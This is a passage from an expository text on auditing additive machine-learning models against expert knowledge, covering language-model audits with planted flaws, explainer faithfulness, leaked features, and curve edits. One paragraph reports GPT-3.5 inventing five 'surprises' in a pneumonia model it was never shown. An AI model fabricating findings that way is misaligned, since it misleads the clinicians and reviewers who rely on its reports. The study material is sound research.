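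Bordt and colleagues turned some curves upside down to test whether GPT-4 was describing them or repeating background knowledge about the subject. Women were far more likely than men to survive the sinking of the Titanic, so the researchers swapped the two values in a model of survival. GPT-4 correctly reported that the model associated being male with higher survival and called this counterintuitive. The researchers also inverted every curve in a model that identifies the flower *Iris setosa*, which has short, narrow petals. GPT-4 reported that the model associated the species with long, wide petals. The published part of its answer recommends checking with experts but doesn't mention that the association is backwards. GPT-4 therefore followed the inverted curves in both tests but clearly flagged the contradiction in only one. The researchers consider this evidence far from conclusive.

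In the 2023 work, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for surprises in a pneumonia model but gave it no model, and it invented five and rated each one. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to look at. But its descriptions of curves changed somewhat when a whole curve moved up or down, because it focused on which parts were above zero instead of on the shape. The researchers had seen people new to EBM plots make the same mistake.

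GPT-4 listed six features in its ranking of surprises in the pneumonia model, but asthma was not among them, although researchers had been writing about its effect for years. A clinician rated GPT-4's comments on the creatinine curve as accurate and potentially useful, but that is one person's opinion of one answer. Neither paper reports how many problems GPT-4 missed.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

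*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reported a test in which the misses could be counted. The test used a much more capable language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The data included 25 features recorded when each patient joined. The two outcomes were death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an EBM, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on patients who joined before April 1995. These eight models were almost equally accurate.

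They then made three flawed copies of each model, which brought the total to 32. Each flawed copy had one of these flaws:

- **An underestimated group.** The flaw subtracts 1 from the log-odds of patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 years old and having a particular type of stroke.
- **A reversed risk factor.** The flaw makes a known danger look protective, or makes old age look safer than youth.
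- **An implausible step.** The flaw adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 179.

The formula for a reversal is

$$f'(x) = f(x) - 2\left[f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here f(x) is the original model's log-odds for a patient, and x_ref is the same patient with the risk factor absent or, for age, set to the median. If drowsiness added 0.8 to the log-odds in the original model, it now subtracts 0.8. In an additive model without interaction terms, this flips the feature's curve upside down around its height at the reference value.

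GPT-6 Astra could only write code that generated artificial patients and retrieved the model's log-odds for them. It could not see the model's curves, its internal parameters or any patient records. It audited each model in three separate sessions, each typically taking 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first session, and a program applied them. They also checked for cheating and found no attempt to look inside the models during these 96 sessions.

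In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula that approximated the model. These formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds among later patients, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that the researchers fitted. GPT-6 Astra could therefore work out what the models computed, but its formulas typically had 128 terms and would be no easier for a doctor to check than the models themselves.

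It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so they count as 24 independent results, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It found all six flaws in the EBMs every time. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first.

All three failures came from one flaw, the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) in the logistic regression for death. It was the smallest reversal in the test, with an original effect of 0.29 in log-odds, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model, a 20% reduction in the odds, is even smaller, at −0.22 on the same scale. The 96% therefore applies to large flaws, most of which multiply or divide a patient's odds by about 2.7, and an effect as small as the asthma one could easily go unnoticed.

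### Why the list of problems was so long

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems besides the planted flaws. Across the 96 runs it reported 1,132 problems, and more than four-fifths of them were steps. The EBMs had the longest lists, with an average of 22.5 problems in each run, followed by the boosted trees with 19.0. The neural networks averaged 4.1 and the logistic regressions only 1.5. Boosted trees and EBMs are both made of steps, so there were always more of them to report.

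A program could check 1,089 of the reports against the models, and 60% failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step had to change the score by at least 0.25 on average, and a group's risk had to be off by at least as much. After seeing the results, the researchers sorted the failures into three classes:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
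| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Present only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but small. The small steps had a median size of 0.15, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 11.4%, and one in eight was below 0.05. The 15% that the program couldn't find are more worrying, because some may have been false and others may have been true only of an unusual patient that GPT-6 Astra had made up.

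Runs on clean models reported an average of 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 for flawed models. Only 3 of the 24 runs on clean models listed no problems. In the other 21, the first problem on the list passed the check 6 times, and the program couldn't find it in the model 11 times. A high position on the list is therefore informative only if the model is likely to have a serious flaw. Three-quarters of the models in this test had one. If only one model in ten did, about nine in ten of the first-listed problems would be something other than a serious flaw, assuming the same rates. The measured size of a problem is a better guide, and a program can calculate it.

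### Why the script did better, and why that proves little

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that audited the models using the same kind of queries. It searched for groups with unexpectedly high or low risk, checked the direction of ten established risk factors, and looked for the largest step in each continuous feature. It found all 24 flaws and produced 45 reports, none of which failed the check.

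The comparison favours the script over GPT-6 Astra, which had to rely on its own medical knowledge and devise its own search. The script's developers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it the list of risk factors from which they had drawn the reversals. An early version found no planted groups in a trial on simulated outcomes, so they improved its search before the real test. The script also used the same measurements as the check, with thresholds at least as strict, so its reports were almost certain to pass.

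But GPT-6 Astra had help too, from its prompt. The prompt didn't reveal that anybody had planted flaws, but it defined a problem as an effect in the wrong direction, a group with the wrong risk, or an abrupt step with no clinical basis, which are the three kinds of flaw in the test. Naming them turned an open-ended audit into three specific searches, which probably raised the success rate. Asking for abrupt steps probably also lengthened the list of reported problems, because the audited model is made of steps.

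Liu and Yang acknowledge that the test doesn't show what a language model would find if nobody told it which kinds of flaw to look for. A language model could be more useful than a script in that situation, because a script can't find a problem that its author didn't anticipate. For instance, the clotting-time curves had no reversal or step that a rule could have identified as wrong, and the evidence against them was a change in how the hospital took the measurement. It isn't known whether GPT-6 Astra could find such problems, and the answer may differ for other language models and for data that researchers have studied less than this trial.

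### Surprises that did not hold in later patients

GPT-6 Astra also had to list every relationship in the model that a doctor would not expect. Some of these could have been real discoveries, so Liu and Yang tested them on patients who joined the trial from April 1995 onwards. They judged that a relationship held if it was statistically significant in the stated direction after adjusting for all the other features.

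| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that also passed on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, clean models | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan of the training data | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of features | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

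The regression scan's 28% isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 11%, because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The right-hand column gives a fairer comparison, and the two are about equal there. They also found mostly the same relationships. Of the 19 distinct relationships from GPT-6 Astra that passed both tests, the scan had also found 16. The probabilities that GPT-6 Astra attached to its suggestions only weakly predicted which ones would hold.

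A relationship that failed the test may still be real, since a weak effect can miss significance among about 7,600 patients. But all 17 established relationships tested the same way held. When a curve contradicts an expectation and a language model suggests it is a new discovery, that suggestion deserves little weight until someone tests it on new data.

### Dividing the work

No study has compared people and language models on the same flawed models. The share of people who noticed the false spike at 38 (four in eleven) can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 96%, because the flaws, instructions and form of access all differed. But the mistakes that people and language models made in these studies suggest how to divide the work between them.

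A script should do all the calculations. It can measure contrasts, reversals and steps, compare them with the written expectations, and count the patients affected. It works the same way every time and takes almost no resources to rerun. With an additive model, it can work directly from the curves, so its job is easier than that of Liu and Yang's script.

The language model is most useful where nobody has written a rule. Before anybody fits a model, it can draft expectations for hundreds of features, and an expert can correct them. After fitting, it can look for oddities that the script has no test for and suggest possible causes. Each report should name the feature, the two values to compare, and the direction and size of the effect, so that the script can check it. Vague reports are hard to verify. For example, GPT-4 wrote that risk rises with albumin "up to about 2.1", which could describe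 any of three stretches of the curve.

Filtering the reports this way would save experts time. At the readmission team's pace of three minutes per plot, discussing 22.5 reports on an EBM would take more than an hour. If 40% passed the check, as in the audit overall, the remaining nine would take less than half an hour. Sorting those by size and by number of patients affected would put the most serious ones first.

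The experts should then decide which of the remaining effects are wrong and which of those matter. They are also most likely to know that a laboratory has changed its methods or that a column name is misleading. At least two of them should judge each curve separately before discussing it, so that the reviewer can see how much they agree. It also seems wise to withhold the language model's explanations until they have made these separate judgments, because data scientists and doctors both tended to talk themselves into accepting odd curves, and a fluent explanation would make that easier.

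A team can test its own procedure by planting flaws, as Liu and Yang did. With an EBM, the team only has to flip one curve in a copy of the model, or add a step to the curve, and then mix that copy with clean ones. Some planted effects should be as small as the smallest error that would matter in practice. For a hospital worried about another asthma rule, that means an effect of about 0.2, which is smaller than any in the stroke test.

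## What agreement and disagreement prove

The curves that fit experts' expectations explain an additive model no better than the curves that don't. In the pneumonia model, asthma lowers the predicted risk of death because the model subtracts the same amount from the score of every patient with asthma. The plot of this effect surprised doctors, but their expectations don't change how accurately it describes the model.

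You can test faithfulness without an expert by adding up one patient's contributions and the intercept by hand and comparing the total with the model's score. The two should match apart from rounding. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue that even models described as inherently interpretable must be tested for faithfulness. They cite attention weights in language models, which many researchers treated as explanations until later work cast doubt on this.

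They also want to keep human judgement out of the test, because human judgement measures plausibility. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users could tell from highlighted punctuation that the model was wrong, and so make better decisions, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a developer could make the pneumonia plots more convincing by hiding the asthma term while the model still used it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls the pursuit of plausibility in explanations an ethical issue.

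### Where the exactness stops

The curves describe the model exactly only as a full set, so a reviewer who looks only at the single-feature curves misses whatever the interaction terms contribute. They also depend on a fixed convention for dividing the prediction among the terms. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common test in which a faithful method must give the same explanation for any two models that make the same predictions. Additive curves fail this test unless the software has centred and purified them, so a reviewer should confirm that it has done both.

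The curves are also exact only for the inputs the model receives, which may differ from the quantity the expert has in mind. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict income from census data, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. When three bands held roughly equal numbers of people, the oldest ran from 44 to 90, so the model received an age of 67 for everyone in it. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of the 120, the class stayed the same but the contribution that KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) gave to age changed considerably. An additive model trained on such bands would have an exact curve for the band. A reviewer who read it as a curve for age would see no difference between 44 and 90, although the model never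 had the information to learn one.

The gap is larger when an additive model approximates another model. Suppose a black box computes x₁ × x₂ from two independent features that each average zero. Changing x₁ has no effect when averaged over x₂, so the best additive copy is two flat lines, even though the black box uses both features for every prediction. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove more generally that when features are independent, the best additive copy is the sum of the partial dependence curves, and it misses only the variation due to interactions. Each curve shows the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value for every case. The proof doesn't hold for correlated features. On real data, 48% of the results for other explanation methods exceeded the maximum that the proof gives for independent features.

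A stand-in's curves describe the stand-in exactly, but they describe the original model only as accurately as the stand-in imitates it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A reviewer can measure it here by reporting how much of the variation in the original model's predictions the stand-in reproduces. Even if that figure is high overall, the stand-in can still match the original poorly for a small group, such as patients over 100.

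### When a separate method supplies the explanation

If a post-hoc explanation contradicts an expert, either the model or the explainer may be wrong. An additive model's true contributions are known, so it can be used to measure how much of the error comes from the explainer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the EBM as though it were a black box. They compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's own using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

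| Explainer | Kendall's tau | Pairs of features in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number of samples | about 0.626 | 81% |

LIME gets about four of the ten strongest features wrong. The paper describes this as roughly half, but its reported overlap score of 0.45 corresponds to about six features in common.

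Not all of KernelSHAP's shortfall is error. The samples appear to be survey respondents whose explanations the team averaged, and an average over 25 people would be rough even if each explanation were perfect. The EBM also has interaction terms. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that the version of SHAP behind KernelSHAP recovers an additive model's curves exactly if there are no interactions, and otherwise divides each interaction equally among the features involved. KernelSHAP and the EBM's own list can therefore rank a feature differently without either being wrong. In that paper's test on an EBM without interactions, KernelSHAP's values fell almost exactly on the EBM's curve.

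Dividing interactions equally can also hide an effect because, as Liu and Hiabu point out, a feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can cancel. If a patient's age adds 0.3 through its curve and an interaction between age and cancer subtracts 0.6, SHAP assigns half of the interaction to age and reports a contribution of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. An expert would wrongly conclude that the model did not use age.

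LIME does worse in other tests too. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared explainers' results with the true feature contributions in spline models of house prices, reoffending and credit. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of contributions and 1 means an unrelated one, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.709 to 0.949. Part of LIME's error may come from how the comparison set the vertical offset of each contribution, because partial dependence curves also had errors of 0.340 to 0.821 here, even though they match the true curves up to a constant for a model without interactions.

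So a surprising SHAP result for an additive model is usually a reason to examine the model, while a surprising LIME result is a reason to examine LIME first. Agreement with domain knowledge is also ambiguous. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted artefacts. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing an artefact that the user did not already know about, and some indicated reliance on artefacts that the model ignored. Carmichael and Scheirer add that people can adjust an explainer's settings until its output "looks right", in which case an expert's approval shows only that someone chose settings that produced a plausible output.

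### True to the model or true to the data

Even an exactly computed SHAP value depends on a choice that researchers dispute. Suppose a model's score is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but the model doesn't use it. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a person has the value 1 on both. The interventional version of SHAP changes features independently, so it gives x₁ a contribution of 1 and x₂ a contribution of 0.

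The observational version measures how much the expected score changes as one learns each value. Someone who learns x₂ first expects x₁ to be about 0.9, so x₂ gets 0.9 and x₁ gets the remaining 0.1. In the other order, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives x₁ 0.55 and x₂ 0.45, although the model never uses x₂.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because using the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional version changes features independently, which means querying the model on feature combinations that never occur.

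Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the question. When they explained a loan model, applicants lowered their predicted risk of default much more by changing the features the interventional version ranked highest than by changing those the observational version ranked highest. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version found more of the 40 because it shared credit among correlated genes. In a third example, the observational version gave body mass index credit for predicting deaths, even though the model did not include body mass index.

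That last result shows that the interventional version suits a plausibility check better. An expert who knows that weight affects health would approve of the credit the other version gives to weight, and would never learn that the model ignores it. An additive model's curves correspond to the interventional version, so a feature that the model ignores has a flat curve.

A feature effect can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the world, which is what the expert's knowledge concerns. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, and complain that researchers often confuse the two. They design methods for learning about phenomena, but note that even these reveal only associations without further assumptions.

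### Leaked features that look right

A feature leaks if it carries information about the outcome that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked for leaks in their survey of 442,067 adults. With all 39 features, ten very different models scored about 89 on the ranking measure. When the team removed two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, every model lost about 5 points. They concluded that the high accuracy in earlier studies came from such features and not from better algorithms.

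The paper doesn't show the curves for these two features, but a cardiologist would expect angina to go with a past heart attack and would approve a curve that showed this. However, doctors often discover heart disease because of a heart attack, so the diagnosis partly records the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Angina can also come before the heart attack, and a yes-or-no survey question doesn't record which came first, so some of the 5 points may be legitimate.

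Hospital records provide a clearer case. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Their logistic regression scored 97.6. As doctors would expect, cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were all associated with death, with odds ratios of 220, 113 and 98. But hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, so the codes aren't available in time to make a prediction. A reviewer who checked only the direction of each effect would query acute sinusitis, which had an odds ratio of 37, but accept brain death, although both codes have this problem.

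A cap of 3 in log-odds on the size of any effect would catch all four but miss a milder leak. Ramadan and colleagues recommend setting the moment of prediction and establishing when each feature became available from the time the record system stored it. Flags that mark a condition as present on admission are no substitute, because staff assign them after the coding. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used these codes.

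### How much a pass should raise confidence

How strongly a pass supports an effect depends on how often a wrong effect would also pass. An effect is correct if the relationship its curve shows also exists in the world. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident that an effect is correct before checking it, and that a correct effect passes a sign check 95% of the time. The other 5% allows for chance and mistaken expectations. A wrong effect is equally likely to point in either direction, so it passes 50% of the time.

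Of 1,000 such effects, 700 are correct and 665 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 150 of those pass. The share of correct effects among the passes is 665/815, or about 82%. Among the failures it is 35/185, or about 19%. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.50} = 4.43, \qquad \frac{4.43}{1 + 4.43} \approx 0.82$$

Passing the sign check multiplies the odds by only 1.9, while failing it divides them by 10, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. But a failure doesn't show what caused it, because the curve may accurately reflect how patients fared under treatment.

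More data cannot make the sign check much more informative. Even if every correct effect passed, a pass would only double the odds that an effect is correct, and confidence would still round to 82%. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed this problem in psychology, where theories usually predict only a direction. As experiments become more powerful, the chance of finding a significant difference in the direction a worthless theory predicts approaches one half. Physicists predict numbers, so better measurements make their theories harder to confirm by luck.

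A reviewer of an additive model can use the physicists' method. Suppose the published contrast is 0.4, the model's standard error is 0.08, and wrong effects are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An interval from 0.3 to 0.5 then contains 10% of the wrong effects and, with the same allowance for mistaken expectations, about 75% of the correct ones.

| Prediction | Correct effects that pass | Wrong effects that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
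|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero, where confounding favours that direction | 95% | 80% | 73% | 37% |
| Above zero | 95% | 50% | 82% | 19% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 75% | 10% | 95% | 39% |
| Between 0.35 and 0.45 | 45% | 5% | 95% | 57% |

Narrowing the interval from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a pass barely more informative and a failure nearly uninformative, because the model's error now puts most correct effects outside the interval. If more data halved the standard error, 75% of correct effects would fall inside the narrower interval, and a pass would raise confidence to 97%.

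The first row is probably the most realistic for medical records. Experts often learned what they know from patients much like those in the data, so the same confounding can shape both the expectation and the curve. With a leaked feature such as brain death, a misleading effect passes as often as a sound one, so passing the check is no evidence that the effect is sound. The same is true if the reviewer writes the expectation after seeing the curve. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit means little until one knows which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those out, and how likely other results were. All the percentages here are assumptions, but a team can estimate how often its check passes a wrong effect by planting flaws in its own models.

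### Why ten checks may count as four

Suppose the direction of one effect passes the reviewer's check in ten groups of patients from the same hospital. These passes would multiply the odds by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, and raise confidence to 99.9% only if the checks were independent. They may not be, because the groups can share a bias. If a drug looks harmful because doctors reserve it for the sickest patients, it will tend to look harmful in all ten groups.

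Even a small chance of such a shared cause has a large effect. Say that there is a 10% chance that one cause decides all ten results together, and that otherwise the checks are independent. The probability that all ten pass is

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.634$$

for a correct effect and

$$0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0.50^{10} \approx 0.051$$

for a wrong one. The ratio is about 12.5, roughly what four independent checks would give, and confidence rises to 97%. If the chance of a shared cause is 50%, the ratio falls to 3.1. The ten checks are then worth fewer than two, and confidence reaches only 88%.

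Sensible curves for ten different features don't strengthen the evidence for any one of them, because each curve describes a different relationship. The pneumonia model's age curve looks sensible for nearly every patient, but that is little evidence that its asthma term is correct.

When Selbæk and Hammer compared explanation methods, they had 2,000 evaluation runs, but many used the same data. Counting those runs as independent would have been pseudoreplication, so they averaged the runs to one value per dataset before testing for differences. A reviewer can likewise count sources of data instead of refits.

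A new data source helps only if its biases differ from those of the old one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues refitted their EBM to the following year's survey and got curves that matched the earlier ones within their error bands, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the curves. But the second survey relied on the same kind of self-reports, so any bias in people's answers could have affected both. For the asthma effect, one set of records that included patients treated at home would be more informative than many refits to the hospital data.

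## Correcting a curve and what it costs

Once a reviewer has confirmed a contradiction and found its likely cause, the choice of what to do about the model depends on that cause and on how people will use the predictions.

| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the curve and document it | The pattern will continue wherever the model is used, or is too small to affect a decision | Somebody later uses the model for another purpose |
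| Repair the data | The cause is a recording problem, such as missing readings stored as zero | The original records may be gone |
| Add the missing variable | An omitted factor explains the curve, and somebody can measure it | The new variable may be a mediator |
| Constrain the curve and refit | The direction is certain, and the data are sparse or noisy | Correlated features take over the forbidden effect |
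| Edit the curve by hand | The curve describes the records correctly but would mislead the decision | The editor may be wrong |
| Drop the feature | The feature is leaked, meaningless or about to change | Other features may carry the same information |

Repairing the data and adding the missing variable are worth considering first, because only these two give the model better information. A repair can be as simple as a hospital marking missing readings as missing instead of entering zero or the average. An EBM's default settings then give the missing readings a separate step, so they no longer distort the curve for real readings. Dropping a feature suits cases like the clotting times that clinicians removed after their laboratory changed its method. When nobody can fix the data, the choice is often between a constraint and an edit.

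### Constraints and edits

A constraint limits what the algorithm can learn during training, for example by requiring one curve to rise, and all the other curves adjust to that limit. An edit changes one curve after training and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The difference matters most when features are correlated. Garve, in *Monotone models*, a feature request on InterpretML's GitHub page, asked for constraints during training. Caruana replied in the thread with the example of a dataset that contains the same feature twice. Suppose that the risk in the records falls by 0.5 in log-odds for each unit of the feature, although experts are sure that it should never fall. An EBM would split the effect evenly between the two copies:

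| Model | Slope of first copy | Slope of second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Constrain the first copy and refit | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flatten the first copy by hand | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop the first copy and refit | none | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The constraint makes the first curve acceptable without changing any predictions. The edit removes half of the effect. Real features are rarely exact copies, so the compensation is usually partial. A reviewer should still check the curves of correlated features after any correction.

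For this reason, InterpretML's documentation generally recommends making a curve monotonic after training. The library's function for doing this adjusts only the single-feature curve, so an interaction term can still reverse the effect for some people. If the whole effect must be monotonic, the documentation advises leaving out every interaction that involves the feature.

Garve objected that a change after training only alters the model's output, and other users expected constrained training to be more accurate. One user in a regulated industry needed every feature to be monotonic. Caruana agreed that constraints during training were best in that case, because every feature that could compensate would also be constrained. The developers later added the option to constrain features during training, but they still recommend editing after training in almost all cases. The exceptions are exploration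 and cases where the relationship is certain, as in some physical systems.

A correct constraint can improve a model that has little data. Poursanidis and colleagues drew 30 noisy points from a known function of five features and fitted polynomials to them. On 5,000 new points, the typical error was 0.032 with constraints on the curves' shapes and 0.065 for the same kind of polynomial without them. The known function satisfied every constraint, so this result applies to correct constraints.

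Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints lower AUC on five sets of credit data, using three boosted-tree programs. These models aren't additive, but the same trade-off applies to them. AUC is the ranking score used in earlier sections, here on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the largest dataset, with over a million loans, constraints lowered AUC by about 0.1% on average. The largest loss was 2.9%, on data about 10,500 Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features. On the same data, the error in the predicted probabilities rose by about 13%.

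Those constraints mostly agreed with the data, because Koklev checked each direction against the training set and left doubtful features free. When Koklev reversed the constraints for one of the programs, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on one dataset it reached 21.2%. After a confirmed contradiction, the trend in the data runs against the expected direction along at least part of the curve, so the loss from correcting it could be closer to these larger figures. Koklev suggests reconsidering any constraint that lowers AUC as much as a reversed one does.

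### Editing with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* introduces GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit an additive model in a web browser without writing code. The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with the step at either end, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part monotonic using isotonic regression, giving more weight to steps with more cases.

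Three panels are meant to prevent careless edits. After each change, the first recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the people in the selected range, or for a group such as women. The second shows how the people in that range differ from everyone else in the data. The third records every edit with a time and a note explaining it, and lets the user undo it. The user must review and confirm all the edits before saving the model.

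The team used the program to remove the drop in risk after age 100 from the pneumonia model. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and it turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. The second panel showed that women were overrepresented among the 28. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, on which the original curve tends to do better, so the measured loss of accuracy is probably a little too high.

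A doctor on the team also edited a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where there were few patients and many readings were probably errors. The doctor raised that part of the curve, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer sick children. The paper points out that the opposite preference might make sense in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. An edit therefore depends on values as well as medical knowledge. This edit is further complicated because the model predicts doctors' decisions to treat, which need not follow the biology of sepsis exactly.

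Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model and gave it the highest possible rating for enjoyment. They volunteered through InterpretML's GitHub page and already built additive models at work, so they were probably a favourable audience. They disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One of those two worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The paper acknowledges that its safeguards can't guarantee against harmful or malicious edits. Zhong and colleagues add that an edited model may no longer predict well, so they search for the closest model that does.

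### Correcting the Christchurch model

A study by Hsiao and colleagues, published in March 2026, shows the possible downside of a much larger edit. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes loose, waterlogged soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways, often towards a river. The team trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground had moved by at least 0.3 metres. It had moved that far at 3,055 sites. The model had a curve for each of five features (groundwater depth, strength of shaking, distance to the nearest river, elevation and slope) and an interaction term for each of the ten pairs.

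Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because more of the soil is waterlogged. But the model's curve was negative at depths of less than 0.7 metres, which made the shallowest groundwater look protective. Only 21 training sites were in that range, and 2 of them had spread. The interaction between groundwater and shaking had a similar problem. It subtracted 0.7 from the score where groundwater was shallow and shaking was strong. There were 35 training sites with that combination, and 2 of them had spread.

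Chance alone is a poor explanation for the first result. About 42% of all sites spread, so about nine of the 21 would be expected to spread. If the sites were independent, two or fewer would spread in about one of every 700 samples of this size. But neighbouring sites often have similar soil, so the 21 may provide only a few independent observations. The team suspects that something missing from the model, such as soil type, prevented spreading at these sites.

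They edited the terms for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river, because these features had a large influence and physics predicts the direction of their effects. They left slope alone because it mattered little, and elevation because it has no clear physical effect and may stand in for soil or nearby rivers.

For groundwater and shaking, they replaced the entire learned curve with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

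$$f(x) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}} + d$$

The curve is steepest at b and levels off at the values d and d + c. The sign of a determines whether it rises or falls, so it cannot do both. To fit the groundwater curve, the team took 100 evenly spaced points on the original and discarded those that looked physically wrong, at depths below 0.7 metres and between 1.0 and 1.5 metres. They then fitted a, b, c and d to the remaining points. Because the points are evenly spaced, a depth with hardly any sites has as much weight in the fit as a depth with hundreds.

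A sigmoid fitted the river curve badly. The original curve peaked at 1.61 about 100 metres from the river, then dropped abruptly to 0.5. The team considered the drop physically reasonable, because ground near a riverbank has room to slide, and drew a step by hand instead. Their explanation may be right, but they chose the step after seeing the curve.

Each interaction term is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. To correct the three terms that join the edited features, the team added the two new curves together for each cell and rescaled the results to the original term's range. They replaced a cell only if the new value differed from the old one by more than 40% of that range:

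$$\frac{|\text{new} - \text{old}|}{\text{highest old} - \text{lowest old}} > 0.4$$

This changed about 12% of the cells in the term for groundwater and shaking. The team also tried dividing each difference by the cell's old value instead of the term's range, but this worked badly. For example, in a hypothetical term that runs from −1 to 1, changing a cell from −0.7 to 0.6 is a difference of 65% of the range, so the 40% rule replaces the cell's value. Changing a cell from 0.01 to 0.11 is a difference of only 5%, so that cell stays. Dividing by the old values instead gives 186% and 1,000%. The team's 600% threshold for this method would therefore replace the second cell's value, which was harmless, but leave the troublesome first cell unchanged.

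The selective rule preserves most of what the model learned from the data, but the replacement values are sums of two single-feature curves rather than true interactions. Purification moves such sums out of an interaction term. In the replaced cells, the edited model counts groundwater and shaking twice. The team also left the interaction between elevation and shaking unchanged, although it was the original model's most important term. Stronger shaking could therefore still lower the prediction at some elevations.

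### What the edit cost

| On the test sites | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Share of predicted spreading that occurred | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Share of actual spreading that the model predicted | 0.70 | 0.71 |

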